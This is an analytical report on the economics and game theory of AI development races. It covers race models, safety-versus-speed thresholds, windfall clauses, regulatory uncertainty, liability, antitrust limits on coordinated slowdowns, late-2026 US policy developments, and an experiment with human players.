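| 0.7 | 0.1 | Below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | Above 5.91 |

The middle range is an assurance game. A smaller prize or a less predictable contest makes restraint easier, because racing then gains less.

The loss from a disaster affects the decision here because a state can change the probability of one. In the first row, a state that races against a pausing rival raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 12.3 per cent. A state that pauses against a racing rival lowers it only from 15 to 12.3 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. A disaster therefore has to be much worse to justify pausing alone than to justify pausing when the rival also pauses.

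If one state leads by 0.2, *W* is 1 and σ is 0.1, both states race when *C* is below 1.35 and both pause when *C* is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader accepts this because it is still slightly ahead after slowing down and has a 62 per cent chance of winning safely.

The same arithmetic applies to companies, but their *C* could be much smaller, because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth. If a company cared only about money, and would still have a business worth half the gain from winning if it lost the race, its *C* would be 0.5. It would then race in both of the rows where *W* is 1. Executives who also counted their own lives and everyone else's would have a far higher *C*.

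Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see the potential loss as increasingly serious, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and new state safety institutes. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is getting closer, because the choice depends on the loss relative to the prize, and governments may also expect more from winning than they used to.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

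Gan estimates how much each incentive contributes to a race between three equal labs. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan measures the benefit of delay by the "value of a month", the amount by which the total hazard over this period falls if every lab takes a month longer.

A lab that delays by a month on its own loses 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because its profits come later, and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win the commercial prize. It also removes only a third of the hazard that a month's delay by all three labs would remove. It therefore accepts the delay only if removing the full hazard would be worth at least three times 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, or about 8.3 per cent. If the labs decided together, no lab's chance of winning would change,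 and each would accept the delay if removing that hazard were worth at least 0.25 per cent.

Gan divides the 8.3 per cent into three parts. Discounting, the preference for earlier profits, accounts for 0.25 points. Another 0.5 points come from harm to others, since each lab ignores two-thirds of the hazard that its speed adds. The contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 7.5. The next table shows what happens when Gan removes the contest, the harm to others or both. (The figure of 37 months follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.)

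| Incentives besides discounting | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and harm to others | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Harm to others only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (a common rule for all labs) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between the race and the common rule, but removing it after the harm to others closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two incentives reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every reason for speed three times as much weight relative to the hazard.

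Gan derives the 7.5 points from an assumption that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, not from data on real companies. Gan then works out what incentive would make labs do so, and attributes to the contest whatever the other two parts leave unexplained. The 75 per cent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead, removing the contest first closes 69 per cent of the gap, and the average over the two orders of removal is 44 per cent. If the risk is below about 12 per cent, discounting and harm to others can explain the assumed speed without any contest. So the less dangerous the technology is, the less the prize is needed to explain why labs hurry.

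### Why a laggard may gamble

A company that has fallen behind may expect to lose if it waits. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has or wait until it knows more. With more knowledge, it can deploy a more capable version, or an equally capable one at less risk, and with full knowledge it can deploy safely. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, so *e* again measures enmity.

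A simplified version shows when the laggard gambles. Suppose the leader is certain to win if the laggard waits. If the laggard deploys now, it causes a disaster with probability *d* and wins with probability *w*. Otherwise it loses as before. Its expected payoff from deploying is −*d* − (1 − *d* − *w*)*e*, which is better than −*e* if

*e*(*d* + *w*) > *d*.

With an 11 per cent chance of disaster and a 19 per cent chance of winning, the laggard gambles if enmity is above about 0.37. If its chance of winning is only 4 per cent, enmity must be above about 0.73. The laggard is therefore most dangerous when it hates losing and is close enough to have a real chance of winning. The full model's condition also multiplies enmity by the chance that the laggard's attempt ends the race, but the threshold is different.

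If such a laggard catches up, the race can become safer. In one of Stafford and colleagues' numerical examples, a player with more knowledge can deploy the same capability with a 1 per cent risk of disaster instead of 11 per cent. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, catching up makes the race more dangerous, because the laggard waits while it is behind and deploys once it is level. Equal rivals are the most dangerous case in the 2013 race model, but in Stafford and colleagues' model a cut in safety only improves the odds of winning, and a player that waits may learn to deploy safely.

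The logic also applies to companies. Stafford and colleagues find similar behaviour when a disaster harms only the player that causes it. A company that loses the race might still license the winner's technology or serve another market, so its enmity is probably lower than a hostile state's. A company that would go bankrupt unless it caught up has much more reason to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In an example with enmity of 0.3, both players always deploy their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 per cent, but they can both hold back if its risk is above about 20 per cent. Safety work that cut the risk from 21 per cent to just under 17 could therefore make a disaster more likely.

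Gan finds a milder effect. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, labs race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 66 per cent. It would fall to 63 per cent if the labs kept to their original speed.

### Sharing the winner's gains

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" in 2020, under which AI developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add this promise to the 2013 race model. Let *t* be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let *x* measure how firms feel about the donation, from 0 (as good as winning the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces enmity from *e* to

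*e*(1 − *t*)/(1 − *tx*).

In the earlier example from that model, the leader was ahead by 0.2, enmity was 0.5 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. If *x* is 0.2, the clause has the following effects.

| Share pledged | Enmity after the pledge | Leader's safety | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
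| 65% | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Although the leader promises away most of the prize, its expected payoff more than doubles because the chance of disaster falls from 60 per cent to zero. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from the clause when the race is most dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it is already completely safe has no selfish reason to sign. Firms can avoid the problem of signing alone by having the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed.

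The harder problem is making the winner pay. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with such powerful technology might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Bova and colleagues show that firms would rarely want to leave the clause as they learned more about each other's capabilities during the race, but a firm is most tempted to break its promise after it has won.

Sharing also helps in the other models. In Tan's example with a loss of 200, the suicide region disappears if the follower is sure to receive 44 per cent of the value. In Gan's example, cutting the prize from half to a quarter of the industry's final value lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent.

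However, sharing money does not remove the saviour premium. In Tan's example, the system is worth 40, the loss is 200, and the developer thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to work and its rival's 70 per cent. If the two split the value equally, leading is worth −34 and following −46, so the developer still deploys first. A windfall clause therefore helps companies that fear losing profits more than it helps companies that fear each other's carelessness.

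### What a firm would have to estimate

These models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what one player achieves by holding back. In general, a firm gains by delaying if

(fall in the chance of disaster) × (its loss from a disaster) > (expected gains it gives up).

The first term varies widely from model to model.

| Model and situation | Chance of disaster if the player hurries | If it holds back |
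|---|---|---|
| Tan, numerical example | 20% | 20% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rival that races | 15% | 12.3% |
| Roussel and colleagues, equal rival that pauses | 12.3% | 0% |
| Gan, one of three labs slows to the common rule's pace | 75% | 57% |

The starting levels are assumptions, so the changes matter more. In Tan's model the first term is zero, and no disaster, however large, can change the choice between racing and waiting. In Gan's, each lab's own research adds to the danger, so a lab that slows down reduces the total even if its rivals continue. The fall to 57 per cent also includes a partial response by the other two labs, which cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can achieve more by slowing down because their rivals can see it and do the same.

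A firm would have to estimate how much more it would earn by coming first than second, and how much a month's delay would reduce its chance of coming first. Its sales after a rival's release offer some evidence on both, though past products may be a poor guide to a much more powerful one. How large a loss it assigns to a disaster depends partly on its values, since it has to decide whether to count only its shareholders' money or other people's lives as well.

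The fall in the chance of disaster is the hardest to estimate. It depends on how safe the firm's and the rival's systems are and whether the rival would wait too. A firm that overrates its own care will also overrate the benefit of going first. Small errors can reverse the decision. In Tan's example with a loss of 200, a developer should go first if it thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to deploy, but wait if it puts the chance at 40 per cent.

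## How uncertainty about regulators changes the choice

A developer that skips a precaution to go faster may have to add it later if a government requires it. Suppose the safety work costs 10 now. A developer that puts it off gains 5 by racing ahead, but must pay 40 to retrofit its systems if a rule arrives. If *q* is the probability of a rule, investing now is worth −10 and waiting is worth 5 − 40*q*. Investing is better when 40*q* is greater than 15, so the developer invests only if it puts the chance of a rule above 37.5 per cent. (The example counts only regulatory costs. A developer that also wants to prevent a disaster would invest at lower odds.)

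### What the rule requires, who enforces it and whom it binds

A developer may be fairly sure that a rule is coming without knowing what it will require. If early work has only a 50 per cent chance of satisfying the rule, the developer still faces the retrofit half the time, so investing is worth −10 − 20*q* and the threshold doubles to 75 per cent. If the chance of a match is below 37.5 per cent, early investment loses money even when a rule is certain.

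Enforcement matters because a developer can also ignore a rule. Suppose the fine is 100 and the regulator catches 30 per cent of offenders. Ignoring the rule then costs 30 on average, which is less than the retrofit, and the threshold for investing early is a 50 per cent probability of a rule. If the regulator catches only 10 per cent, the expected fine is 10. The developer saves 15 by waiting, so waiting is better even if a rule is certain.

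Finally, the rule may not cover every company, in which case exempt rivals continue development while the developer stops to comply. If this adds 10 to the cost of a retrofit, the threshold falls to 30 per cent. An uneven rule therefore gives a company subject to it more reason both to prepare for the rule and to lobby against it.

| Situation | Cost that early work avoids if a rule comes | Chance of a rule needed to invest |
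|---|---|---|
| Known content, certain enforcement | 40 | 37.5% |
| Half chance that early work satisfies the rule | 20 | 75% |
| 30% chance of a fine of 100 | 30 | 50% |
| 10% chance of a fine of 100 | 10 | Never enough |
| Rule exempts rivals | 50 | 30% |

If the rule binds everyone and nobody is ready, all the developers stop together. The retrofit might then cost each of them only 30, which by itself would raise the threshold to 50 per cent. But a developer that had prepared could take customers from its rivals while they caught up. If those customers were worth 10, the threshold would return to 37.5 per cent.

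### Forestalling a rule, or backing one that costs rivals more

Companies can also change the chance of a rule, which this section has so far treated as fixed. One reason to act early is to make a rule seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett, models this for industrial pollution. Citizens who want stricter laws have to organize and lobby, which is expensive. If companies clean up enough on their own, a law would no longer add enough to justify the expense. In the paper's American data, companies cut toxic emissions more where conservation groups had more members, which is consistent with a stronger threat of regulation leading to more voluntary action.

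Suppose a developer thinks a rule is 60 per cent likely and its early work has a 50 per cent chance of satisfying it. Investing is worth −22 and waiting −19, so it waits. If investing would also cut the chance of a rule to 30 per cent, investing would be worth −16 and the developer would invest. However, each company would rather leave the investing to the others. If three rivals have already brought the chance down to 30 per cent, the fourth company gets −7 by waiting and at best −10 by investing.

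Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett find conditions under which everybody gains when companies forestall a rule, because citizens get much of what they wanted without paying for a political fight. But citizens have to be able to see what companies are doing, and they can measure the smoke from a factory far more easily than the care that went into an unreleased model.

A company may instead want a rule because the rule would hurt its rivals more. Suppose mandatory testing costs every developer 10. A large developer can absorb this, but a small one may have to leave the market. If it leaves, and the large developer picks up customers worth 15, the large developer gains 5 from the rule, whether or not the tests make anyone safer. A developer that has already done the safety work has even more to gain, because only its rivals would have to retrofit their systems.

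Wanting to forestall regulation and wanting to burden rivals with it can both lead a company to early safety work, but they lead to opposite positions on legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei reports that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. He now wants rules modeled on those for aircraft. Independent assessors would have to test the largest models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block a release. A company trying to forestall regulation would be unlikely to ask for this, but one trying to burden its rivals might, as might one that is sincerely worried.

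Some officials suspect self-interest when AI companies lobby for new regulations while asking for exemptions from competition law. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American agency that enforces competition and consumer protection law, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of such companies (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

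A company's support for rules that burden it more than its rivals would be better evidence of its motive. Amodei included speed limits in the outline of legislation published in November, and these would bind the fastest developer first. This is some evidence of sincerity, though a limit that held everyone back equally would also protect the leader's position.

### When penalties help and when they slow useful work

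In *To regulate or not*, the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues ask when a regulator should penalize careless developers. They simulate 100 developers competing in pairs. A careless developer works *s* times as fast as a careful one, but with probability *d* a disaster wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, but they sometimes make mistakes or experiment. The model calculates which strategies become common in the long run.

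In a short race, almost all the value lies in the final prize. Two careful developers share it. Two careless ones share it too, but they finish *s* times sooner, so they earn *s*(1 − *d*) times as much per unit of time. They therefore do better than two careful ones if

*d* < 1 − 1/*s*.

A careless developer that meets a careful one takes the whole prize. Carelessness is risk-dominant, or better at even odds, if

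*d* < 1 − 1/(3*s*).

When carelessness makes developers 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. In the table, winning the whole prize at a careful developer's speed is worth 1. A careful developer that competes with a careless one gets nothing.

| Risk of disaster | Both careful | Careless against careful | Both careless | Strategy that spreads | Better for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
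| 20% | 0.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | Careless | Careless |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | Careless | Careful |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.23 | Careless | Careful |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.08 | Careful | Careful |

Penalties help only in the middle range, between 33 and 78 per cent. Above that range, developers are careful even without penalties because they fear their own ruin. Below it, penalties slow work that would have benefited the developers as a group. Within the middle range, the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma at 60 per cent, but above about 67 per cent they form an assurance game, in which enough trust could replace the penalty.

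The effect of detection depends on how much a developer loses when caught. In this model, a careless developer that is caught loses only its income for that round. With the values that Han and colleagues use for a short race, and a 60 per cent risk of disaster, a careless developer facing a careful one earns 61 per round if it is never caught and 60 if it is always caught. Two careful developers earn 51 each. Even perfect detection therefore does almost nothing to deter carelessness when the prize is large and the penalty small.

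If a developer that was caught instead lost the prize itself, and nobody else collected it, a 44 per cent chance of detection would be enough to make carefulness spread. This is an argument for letting regulators block a release, which takes away much more than a fine on current sales would. In this model, that power can also do harm. At a 20 per cent risk of disaster, the developers do better if all are careless, but a chance of detection above 72 per cent would make them careful.

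Detection matters much more in a long race, where developers depend on the income from each round. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) set out the payoffs round by round in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. With their main values and no detection, carelessness spreads if the risk of disaster is below 64 per cent, although two careless developers do better than two careful ones only if the risk is below 50 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, carefulness spreads however small the risk of disaster is, even though two careless developers would earn more than two careful ones if that risk were below 33 per cent. This is why *To regulate or not* recommends encouraging some risk-taking in a long race.

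The recommendation depends on whose losses count. Welfare in the model is the developers' average gain. If a disaster in the short race also makes outsiders lose as much as the prize is worth, carelessness is better overall only when the risk of disaster is below 17 per cent, instead of 33. If outsiders lose nine times the value of the prize, the limit is about 3 per cent. For a technology that might cause a catastrophe, the range of risks in which penalties do more harm than good could be very small.

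In the long race, developers can partly do the regulator's job themselves. Some developers in Han and colleagues' model start carefully and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Against careless rivals, they do better than developers that are always careful when detection is rare, and worse when it is common. Copying is much less useful in a short race, because a developer that starts slowly may have lost the prize before it can copy its rival.

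Cimpeanu and colleagues also vary who competes with whom. Carelessness becomes much rarer when a few developers have far more competitors than the rest, but almost nothing changes when every developer has the same number. In the first case, a regulator might influence the whole industry through those few developers. The leading AI companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the second case, though the first may better describe the many smaller companies around them.

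### Liability and insurance

Even without a new rule, a developer may have to pay for harm it causes. Suppose that, in the opening example, waiting also leaves a 2 per cent chance of an accident that does 300 of damage, and early safety work would prevent it. If the developer is liable for the damage, this adds 6 to the expected cost of waiting, and the threshold for investing falls from 37.5 to 22.5 per cent.

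The effect is weaker if the developer cannot pay the full damages. With assets of 100, it loses at most 100 in the accident, so its expected loss is 2 and the threshold is 32.5 per cent. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". The bigger the possible disaster, the smaller the share of the harm that liability can make a developer take into account. A developer that expects a government bailout will take even less of the harm into account.

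An insurer could correct this by charging careless developers more. If developers that skipped the safety work paid a premium of 6 and those that did it paid nothing, the threshold would return to 22.5 per cent, whatever the developer's assets. But if everyone paid the same premium, being careful would not lower a developer's premium, and the insurer would bear the cost of an accident. Developers would then have less incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard.

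In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents that strike people other than a company's customers, because the market does little to punish companies for those accidents. Insurers can inspect companies, pay for safety research and refuse to cover bad practices. But insurers have also underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged clients to treat requirements as a formality or hide information.

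A developer with few assets would not choose to pay 6 for protection against an expected loss of 2, so this insurance probably has to be compulsory. Trout proposes a narrow requirement covering catastrophic risks at a few major developers, preferably through a specialized insurer that they own jointly. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) However, no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so insurance cannot replace rules to prevent one.

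### What developers could expect in late 2026

American developers had conflicting evidence about whether rules were coming. In September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). In early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Later that month, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

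The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came between these statements. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe it as a set of voluntary commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

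The Accord could forestall legislation or help bring it about. It refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A company could have good reason to sign even if it planned to change nothing. For example, if a rule would require a developer to make a retrofit costing 40, and signing cost 1 but made the rule 10 percentage points less likely, signing would reduce the developer's expected retrofit cost by 4. A signature is therefore weak evidence of how much a company will spend on safety.

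It was just as hard to predict what a law would require. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft House bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. In July, six House members backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk under one national standard. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that by September Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also have overridden state laws.

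Pre-emption, the overriding of state law by federal law, affects both what rules would require and how likely a binding rule is. Work that a developer has done to meet California's rules might not meet a federal standard, which makes early investment less attractive. If Congress removed state rules and put little in their place, a binding rule would become less likely. But a single national standard would bind all American rivals equally and give companies one target to prepare for.

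A developer can also face enforcement under existing law. The FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency can already act against deceptive practices, and it might argue that a company deceives its customers by breaking a published safety promise. Such enforcement would make promises more credible, but cautious lawyers might also advise companies to promise less.

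In Europe, companies were uncertain only about when the rule would take effect. An amendment to the European Union's AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These duties mainly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, so they do little to limit how fast a developer may train its next model. The postponement still benefited companies that had put off the work. If a later deadline doubled the racing gain in the opening example from 5 to 10, the threshold for investing early would rise from 37.5 to 50 per cent. Companies may also expect the next deadline to slip.

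### Competition law and agreements to slow down

Some of the companies' legal risk comes from slowing down together. American competition law allows a company to slow down on its own, even if it is watching its rivals, but generally forbids competitors to agree to compete less. In September 2026 four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies made an illegal deal, largely on 12 September. Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace came out that day, and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, responded that they agreed with it. The plaintiffs say they don't object to companies slowing down individually.

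The case relies on what the companies said in public. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that both remarks are now in the complaint. Statements of support may therefore create legal risk even when they are too easy to make to convince a rival.

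Even a small legal risk can make restraint harder. In the original assurance game, a developer needed to be two-thirds sure that its rival would pace. If pacing together brings an expected legal cost of *x*, the developer must think the probability that its rival will pace is above 2/(3 − *x*). A cost of 0.5 raises this threshold to 80 per cent. At a cost of 1, racing is at least as good as pacing, however much the developer trusts its rival.

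The pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe needs no agreement, because each company responds to what it sees the other do. Competition law is therefore less of an obstacle to it than to a pact. But companies that are afraid to talk have to guess each other's intentions from their actions, and a deployment lag makes those actions hard to see. Directly exchanging plans for training runs could look like collusion, so it would be safer for each company to report separately to a government or an independent auditor.

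Some companies asked for an exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the idea, according to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senators had earlier tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse" but propose a way to structure safety talks.

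People disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law is already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel, or whether companies need clearer guidance. Sharing a method for testing models is easier to defend than agreeing on a release date, because it need not reduce what customers can buy. But a slowdown is meant to delay new capabilities, so it is the form of cooperation most likely to need permission.

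### Freedom to slow down or protection for incumbents

A clear rule can remove several doubts at once. The developer in the earlier example waited when it thought a rule was 60 per cent likely and its work had a 50 per cent chance of complying. If it knew that the rule was coming and what it required, it would invest, because investing would be worth −10 and waiting −35. If the rule binds rivals too, a developer can also be careful without falling behind them, as with the shared minimum standard in the 2013 race model. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored the FRONTIER Act, promised "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

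Clarity about future regulation helps safety only if the rules are good. A firm promise never to regulate would also end the uncertainty, but the developer in the example would then save 15 by not investing. A rule that comes too early may require the wrong precautions. Amodei thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 would probably have imposed pointless work and missed the most important risks, which is why Anthropic supported transparency first. Waiting allows better rules, but companies have to guess what they will be until then.

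The case against regulation is that it protects the companies already at the top. A fixed cost for audits and lawyers is small for a company with billions in revenue but can ruin a new one. Established companies also have more influence over how rules are written. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this advantage by putting heavier duties on the largest developers. But a lighter rule for smaller companies can leave a close rival free to cut corners on safety, and in the 2013 model a standard that bound only the leader was more dangerous than no standard.

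A rule that protected incumbents by keeping new companies out could make the race safer, because in most of the race models more competitors mean more danger. Customers would pay higher prices, though, and a few companies would gain more power. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe may accept that trade-off. But the possible safety benefit is a poor reason to trust incumbents to write the rules, because they would profit from high barriers whether or not those barriers made anyone safer.

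The design of a rule affects how much it entrenches established companies. A fee or licence that costs every company the same burdens newcomers most, while testing requirements that grow with a model's capability mainly burden the leaders. An exemption from competition law carries a greater risk of entrenchment than a public standard, because it could let the largest companies agree on the terms among themselves. A government that wants a slower pace can avoid much of this risk by setting the limit itself and applying it to every developer whose models are capable enough to be dangerous.

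## How people and AI models play the race in experiments

The race models assume that players weigh the odds correctly, but real people often don't. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play a two-player race based on the simulations in *To regulate or not*.

### The rules

Each player represents a company. In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time, then see each other's choice. Safe moves a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so the average length is nine rounds and players don't know which round will be the last. The player with more steps wins 100 points, and tied players get 50 each.

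Players also earn a small amount in each round. Each gets 1 point if both play Safe and 2 if both play Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player gets 2.4 and the Safe player gets 0.6.

At the end, a winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned in the race. The chance of this is a maximum risk, fixed in advance, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played Unsafe. Tied players face the same risk, but a loser faces none.

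Here is a race with a maximum risk of 60 per cent that happens to end after round five.

| Round | Player A | Player B | Total steps (A, B) | Points this round (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 2, 2.5 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 3.5, 4 | 2, 2 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 5, 5 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 6.5, 6 | 2.4, 0.6 |

Player A wins by half a step and has 108.4 points, including the prize. It played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so it has a 36 per cent chance of losing everything, and its expected payoff is 69.4. Player B keeps its 6.6 points.

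If A had played Safe in the last round, the race would have ended in a tie. A would have had 57 points and a 24 per cent risk, for an expected payoff of 43.3. The extra half step therefore raised A's expected payoff far more than the extra risk lowered it. This would still be true at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, where A's expected payoff would be 49.9 with the extra half step and 36.5 without it.

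The paper's formulas also give the average payoffs for players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the race is an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival. At 60 per cent, a player who had to pick one course for the whole race should pick Safe only if at least 68 per cent sure that the rival would too. At 90 per cent, a 3 per cent chance of the rival picking Safe would be enough.

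Players can earn more by switching between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins the prize with only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, even at the highest maximum. That is worth 99 points, compared with 59 for a tie. Against a rival who always plays Unsafe, a player can choose Safe once and Unsafe from then on. That player finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and earns 16.6 points on average, which at the 90 per cent maximum is more than twice what a tie would earn. Choosing Unsafe often is therefore not always reckless in this game.

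### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. About a quarter dropped out, mostly because they ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people with an average age of 28.5. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5 that depended on their results. The prize for winning the race was worth £2.

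| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no difference, although the calculation above suggests that a cautious player needs far less trust in the rival at 90 per cent. A group at 10 per cent risk, which they added later, played Unsafe somewhat more often, but 69 per cent of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent of those in the group at 60 per cent risk. Once the analysis adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the effect of the risk level is too small to distinguish from chance.

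People responded much more clearly to each other. The odds of an Unsafe choice were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. Someone with a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have a 70 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe.

The effect was smaller in a second analysis that gave each pair its own baseline tendency towards Unsafe play. Among people who had just played Safe, the rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of playing Unsafe next by 1.3 instead of 1.9, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the software had matched people at random, so any tendency a pair shared probably developed from how the two had treated each other in earlier rounds. That is also conditional behaviour, though slower than an immediate reply. People in many other repeated-game experiments also tend to copy their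 partner's last move, which makes this the study's best-supported finding.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result is only just statistically significant, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out how people played in the first round. After people had played Unsafe, those further ahead appeared slightly more likely to do so again. One likely reason is that Unsafe choices put people in the lead, so the leaders include many who like to play that way. The results are compatible with the theory that players who are behind gamble, but they don't establish it. The rules also encourage catching up, because a player who is behind faces no risk from Unsafe choices unless that player catches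 up with the leader.

Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. People who chose riskier gambles did not play Unsafe more often. If the same were true of executives, appointing cautious people would do little to slow a race. But the gambles paid at most £1.40, and choices over such small sums may be a poor predictor of how someone would act with a company at stake.

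The researchers had planned to test the effects of the maximum risk and of attitudes to risk. They examined the effects of the rival's last move and race position only after seeing the data, so those findings need a new experiment to confirm them. Together, all the factors they measured explain only a small part of why people chose as they did.

### Why companies may behave differently

Participants risked only a £2 prize, whereas a frontier developer could lose its business but could also win far more. It is hard to say whether these higher stakes would make a developer more or less careful than the participants.

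The risk in the game is also private, because a setback wipes out the winner's earnings but doesn't affect the rival. The experiment therefore can't test whether fear of a shared disaster makes firms slow down, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. To test that, the setback would have to hit both players, and the payoffs would have to change too, because player B in the example had only 6.6 points to lose.

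Participants saw their rival's choices, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a deployment lag hides much of this from companies. Seeing this information immediately should make mutual restraint easier, but people still played Unsafe more than half the time. Other features of the experiment should make restraint harder. Participants were strangers who could not talk or make agreements, and the race was so short that half a step could decide who got the whole prize, while companies compete for years and can share a market.

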